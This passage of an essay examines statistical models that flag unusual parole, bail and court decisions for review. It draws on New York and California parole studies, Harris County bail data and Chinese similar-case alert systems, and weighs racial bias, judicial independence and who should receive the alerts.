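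*Machines Finding Injustice* sets out the method but doesn't test it on a parole board. Copus tried the idea on California hearings in a dissertation, *Machine Learning and the Reliability of Adjudication*. Laqueur and Copus's New York parole study used a different model, which predicted rearrest. According to UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions* (2023), they had 91 facts about each of 4,168 people paroled between 2012 and 2015. They checked the model on 6,784 people whom the board had refused and later released. They estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate and eliminated racial disparities in release without raising the arrest rate. The check isn't perfect, because those 6,784 people were older when released than when the board refused them.

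### The usual decision may be wrong

If the New York estimate is right, many of the board's mistaken refusals were typical of its decisions in similar cases. Suppose a board releases 30 per cent of prisoners with a certain kind of file but should release nearly all of them. Each refusal in that group has a degree of error of only 0.3, so none reaches the top of the list.

A model of past decisions measures how consistent a decision is with the others. Laqueur and Copus acknowledge this. They count a decision as an error if most judges would think it was one, and they want to help courts apply their own standards.

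One defence of trusting the majority is Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about voting. If nine judges vote independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 73 per cent of the time. But if each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 27 per cent of the time. Pooling votes strengthens the judges' tendency to be right or wrong. In the American city where about 90 per cent of bail judges did worse than the tool, a model of the judges' usual decisions might well have flagged the other 10 per cent.

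A bias that all the members share causes the same problem. In *The Recon Approach*, Bell, Hong and colleagues (2021) describe tools they were building to analyse California parole decisions. People often suggested that they build only the part that flags outliers, but they refused because using that part alone could entrench racial bias. Suppose a board sees equal numbers of white and Black prisoners with otherwise identical records, and releases 60 per cent of the white prisoners and 30 per cent of the Black prisoners. The degree of error for a refusal depends on how the model treats race.

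| How the model treats race | Refusing a white prisoner | Refusing a Black prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Uses race, or facts that stand in for it | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Uses neither | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Predicts as if every prisoner were white | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If reviewers look at every refusal above 0.5, they will see only white prisoners' cases under the first model and none under the second. If the tool also learns from the reviewers' reversals, the first model will keep getting better at finding white prisoners who deserve release. The last row resembles a remedy that Bell and colleagues suggest, but it works only once someone notices the bias. They therefore insist on analysing what influences the board's decisions as a whole, alongside any list of outliers.

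Laqueur and Copus answer that people still make every decision, so the model will change as their views do. That is a good answer for a prejudice that is already fading, but it doesn't help with one that no member has noticed, because the decisions the model learns from won't change.

The method is also of little use when members disagree most. If half the commissioners would release a prisoner and half would refuse, the outcome depends entirely on who hears the case, but *p* is 0.5 and neither result stands out.

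### What the outliers turn out to be

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what a list of outliers would contain. The study covered 22,361 bail cases from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In these cases, 21 magistrates decided whether to release defendants on a personal bond, which requires no payment up front, or to demand money.

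The researchers tried to describe each magistrate's decisions with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about things like the defendant's age and earlier warrants. Many trees may fit a magistrate's decisions about equally well, so the researchers generated all the trees that fit well and picked out the decisions that every tree predicted incorrectly. These made up about 18 per cent of all cases, and between 2 and 33 per cent for individual magistrates.

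They read the paperwork for 100 of these decisions and found an explanation for every one. Some forms contained mistakes, such as ticks beside two incompatible kinds of bond. In other cases, the magistrate knew about charges in another county or about details that the data didn't record. For example, two men faced the same class of family assault charge. The man who had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle got a personal bond, while the man who had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child didn't get one.

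A reviewer should therefore expect many flagged decisions to have good explanations. A refusal with a degree of error of 0.85 doesn't mean that 85 per cent of the board would disagree with it, because the other members might also refuse if they knew what this panel knew. But the Harris County result doesn't prove that the magistrates were right. The researchers read reasons that the magistrates had written themselves, and such reasons will often mention something that isn't in the data but that another magistrate might have thought unimportant. Finding the form errors is also useful, since a wrongly ticked box could keep someone in jail.

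With the unexplained cases removed, small trees matched at least 85 per cent of the decisions of 17 of the 21 magistrates. Removing cases that no good tree can predict is bound to raise the match rate. For the magistrate labelled Judge 4, the best tree matched 66 per cent of decisions before the removal, and a tree matched 92 per cent afterwards.

The magistrates' trees also differed a lot from one another. Decisions in two similar cases matched about 76 per cent of the time when the same magistrate made both, and about 55 per cent of the time when different magistrates made them. The first figure is not strong evidence of careful judging, because a magistrate who refused nine in ten defendants at random would treat similar pairs alike 82 per cent of the time. The gap between the two figures still suggests that the result depends heavily on which magistrate decides the case. In a doctoral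 thesis on 35,105 California parole hearings, Hong likewise found that the choice of commissioner significantly influenced the result.

### Setting aside random cases

Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose prospective benchmarking, which checks the tool rather than the people using it. An agency would reserve a random set of cases for officials to decide manually, and compare the results with those of cases that involved the tool. As in the randomised trials of the PSA, the two sets should be alike apart from the tool.

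California's parole board schedules about 6,000 hearings a year and grants parole in roughly 20 per cent of them. If it used a risk tool and withheld the score in a random 5 per cent of hearings, it would have 300 cases for comparison. Its estimate of the parole rate without the tool would then have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way. The board could detect the tool's effect if it changed 10 per cent of decisions in one direction, but not if it changed 2 per cent.

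The comparison alone wouldn't show which set of decisions was better. To find out, the board could ask experienced members to decide a sample of cases from both sets again, without telling them which panels had seen the score.

A fixed comparison makes it harder for an agency to overstate its own performance. Engstrom and Ho describe Sunnyvale, California, which President Clinton praised in 1993 for measuring everything it did. When its overall performance index fell, the city changed the weights, and when that didn't help, it dropped the index.

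Random cases can also be used to test a list of outliers. Bell and colleagues recommend regularly comparing the cases their tool flags with cases chosen at random. Suppose a board makes 5,000 refusals and the tool flags 500, of which reviewers overturn 150. They also review 200 of the unflagged refusals, chosen at random, and overturn 20. A flagged refusal is then three times as likely to be bad as an unflagged one. But if 10 per cent of the 4,500 unflagged refusals are bad, about 450 bad refusals are missing from the list, three times as many as reviewers found on it. The board couldn't estimate that number by reviewing only flagged cases. Reviewers shouldn't know which cases were flagged, because they may look harder for faults in those.

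The people whose decisions are being checked shouldn't supply all the data. Bell and colleagues describe a California commissioner who refused parole partly because the prisoner contested an aspect of his crime. At a later hearing the prisoner gave the same account, and a different commissioner released him, stating that he did not contest it. If commissioners fill in the form that the model learns from, their version of the facts can make an unusual refusal look normal. Bell and colleagues prefer to extract the facts from the hearing transcripts.

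### What Chinese rules require

Chinese courts have used this kind of comparison before a judgment is final, and the official rules give judges more freedom than some reports suggest. The Supreme People's Court's 2020 guidance on similar-case searches requires a search in some situations, such as when the law on a point is unclear or a court's leaders ask for one.

In July 2022 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Chinese judges had to consult an AI system in every case and explain in writing whenever they rejected its recommendation. But that December the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion under which AI may never decide in place of a judge, its output may serve only as a reference, and users may choose whether to use it. The court's work report of March 2026 also describes AI as assisting judges.

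These accounts are more compatible than they seem. A judge who has to explain rejecting a recommendation still makes the decision, as a New Jersey bail judge does, so AI can "only assist" even if disagreeing with it brings extra work. The accounts do conflict over whether judges can decline to use the system, because a judge who may switch it off can hardly be required to explain every rejected recommendation. The opinion came after the press report and may have changed the rule, or the report may have described some courts' systems as if they were a national requirement. The opinion also allows AI output to serve as a reference for supervising trials, so a superior could still question a judge about departing from it.

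### What fieldwork found

In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, Jiajun Luo, a legal researcher at New York University, draws on fieldwork and documents to describe what happens inside the courts. The systems compare a judge's draft with earlier rulings and administrative guidelines, and issue an alert if it diverges from either. Some also propose a correction. The judge must then justify the deviation to the court's leadership before proceeding.

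This is narrower than what the 2022 press report described, because the judge has to explain only drafts that trigger an alert. In other ways it is more troubling. The judge explains the deviation to a superior, whereas a New Jersey judge's reasons go into a document that the parties can read and challenge. According to Luo, the court's internal authorities, rather than the law, often define which cases count as "similar". They can therefore influence results without giving instructions in individual cases. A draft can also trigger an alert by going against an administrative guideline, even if it agrees with most earlier judgments.

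One provincial high court described a shift from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Luo also reports that judges in a Jiangsu province court whose software drafts whole judgments spoke of "multiple-choice justice". The short account omits how many courts use the alerts, how often they go off, and how often a court's leaders accept a judge's justification. It is good evidence that such systems exist and that some judges feel constrained by them, but weaker evidence about ordinary cases in China.

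### Independence and equal treatment

The objection from judicial independence is that a judge should decide a case on the law and the evidence, free from pressure by people who didn't hear it. A superior who learns of every unusual draft can apply pressure without ordering a result. The judge knows that only an unusual decision will lead to a conversation with the superior, and may give the usual decision even in a case that calls for another, as with the private penalties in the bail model.

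Such pressure also makes the evidence less informative. In *AI-assisted Penal Sentencing*, the philosopher Andrei Poama raises an "epistemic free-riding" objection to judges who adjust their sentences towards what other judges typically impose. One way to put the worry is that the typical sentence is informative only because many judges thought about their cases separately, so a judge who copies it adds no information.

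Alerts can quickly inflate agreement among judges. Suppose 70 per cent of judges grant a certain kind of claim, and the other 30 per cent get an alert. If half of those switch to granting it, 85 per cent of the claims succeed. The system learns from these results, and the next year half of the remaining 15 per cent switch, raising the figure to 92.5 per cent. The agreement now looks overwhelming, although no new legal reasoning lies behind it. Laqueur and Copus largely avoid this problem because their model compares decisions only after judges have made them, though judges who know about the list may still try to stay off it.

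The reply is that courts ought to treat like cases alike, and that independence exists to protect the people being judged. A defendant seems to gain nothing from a magistrate's freedom to be unusually harsh. In Harris County, the decision trees that Manchanda and colleagues fitted to two magistrates gave opposite results in 94 per cent of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. A young defendant there could reasonably complain that the result depended on which magistrate was on duty.

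This reply is strong when two cases really are alike, but a computer can compare only the recorded facts. In the Harris County data, the man who slammed the car door and the man who hit the baby looked much the same. Bell and colleagues quote the American judge Louis Goodman, who defended differences between sentences as the result of judging each case on its own facts: "For abstract uniformity we do not need the judicial process." Equal treatment also doesn't settle which result both people should get. If two magistrates disagree about young defendants, either could be the one who should change.

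Asking a judge to read a few similar cases and explain how this one differs partly addresses both concerns. The judge is less likely to be inconsistent by accident, but can still choose to decide differently. This stops working if the person who hears the explanation also controls the judge's career.

### Who receives the alert

The same alert can help correct an injustice or put pressure on a judge, depending on who receives it. An appeal court is the safest recipient in most respects, because it hears from both sides, publishes its reasons and usually has no say in the judge's promotion. In *Statistical Precedent*, Copus (2020) suggests that American federal appeal courts should use predictions to decide which cases get most of their judges' attention, since the courts already ration that attention in an ad hoc way. Laqueur and Copus would set the cutoff for review according to how much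 the appeal court defers to the original judge, perhaps reviewing decisions that score above 0.5 if it decides afresh and above 0.8 if it overturns only clear errors.

They also suggest that courts could charge higher filing fees for appeals against decisions with a low degree of error. This seems unwise because, in the racial bias example, a Black prisoner whose refusal scored 0.3 would pay more to appeal than a white prisoner with the same record whose refusal scored 0.6.

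California's parole system shows why an extra route to review might be needed. The governor's office reviews every grant of parole but only a small fraction of refusals, and a court can overturn a refusal only if there is "no modicum" of evidence that the prisoner is dangerous. A refused prisoner usually waits three to fifteen years for another hearing. But a refusal doesn't become final for 120 days, which would give the board's own review unit time to reconsider the outliers. As part of the board, the unit may share its habits, but it can act before the prisoner has waited years.

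Sending the alert only to the judge protects independence best. It would suit slips, such as ticking two boxes on a form by mistake, because the judge has every reason to correct them. The US Social Security Administration has a tool that flags errors in draft decisions on disability benefits, and Engstrom and Ho think it may prevent some appeals and reversals. However, a judge who is harsh on principle can ignore a private alert, and the person harmed will never know about it. As with a risk score, the alert should come only after the judge has recorded a provisional view.

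People outside the court can also use alerts. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) describes a model of court cases that could help court observers find missing stay-away orders, which forbid a defendant to approach the person they are accused of harming. In one domestic abuse case, the model estimated a 99.5 per cent chance of such an order at the first step, but none was recorded. Observers can't issue the order, but they can press the court to explain its practice. The unusual decision may have left someone in danger, and checking only for unusual harshness towards defendants would have missed it.

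Prisoners' lawyers would also be natural recipients. A lawyer who knew that the board released 85 per cent of people with files like Reed's could tell a court, and the board could respond by explaining what made his case different. Lawyers and researchers can find such patterns only if they can get the records, so a board that can withhold its data can prevent outsiders from looking for its outliers. Johnson (2025), in *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability*, reports on a lawsuit accusing California's prison department of blocking access to records that researchers wanted in order to test parole decisions for racial bias.
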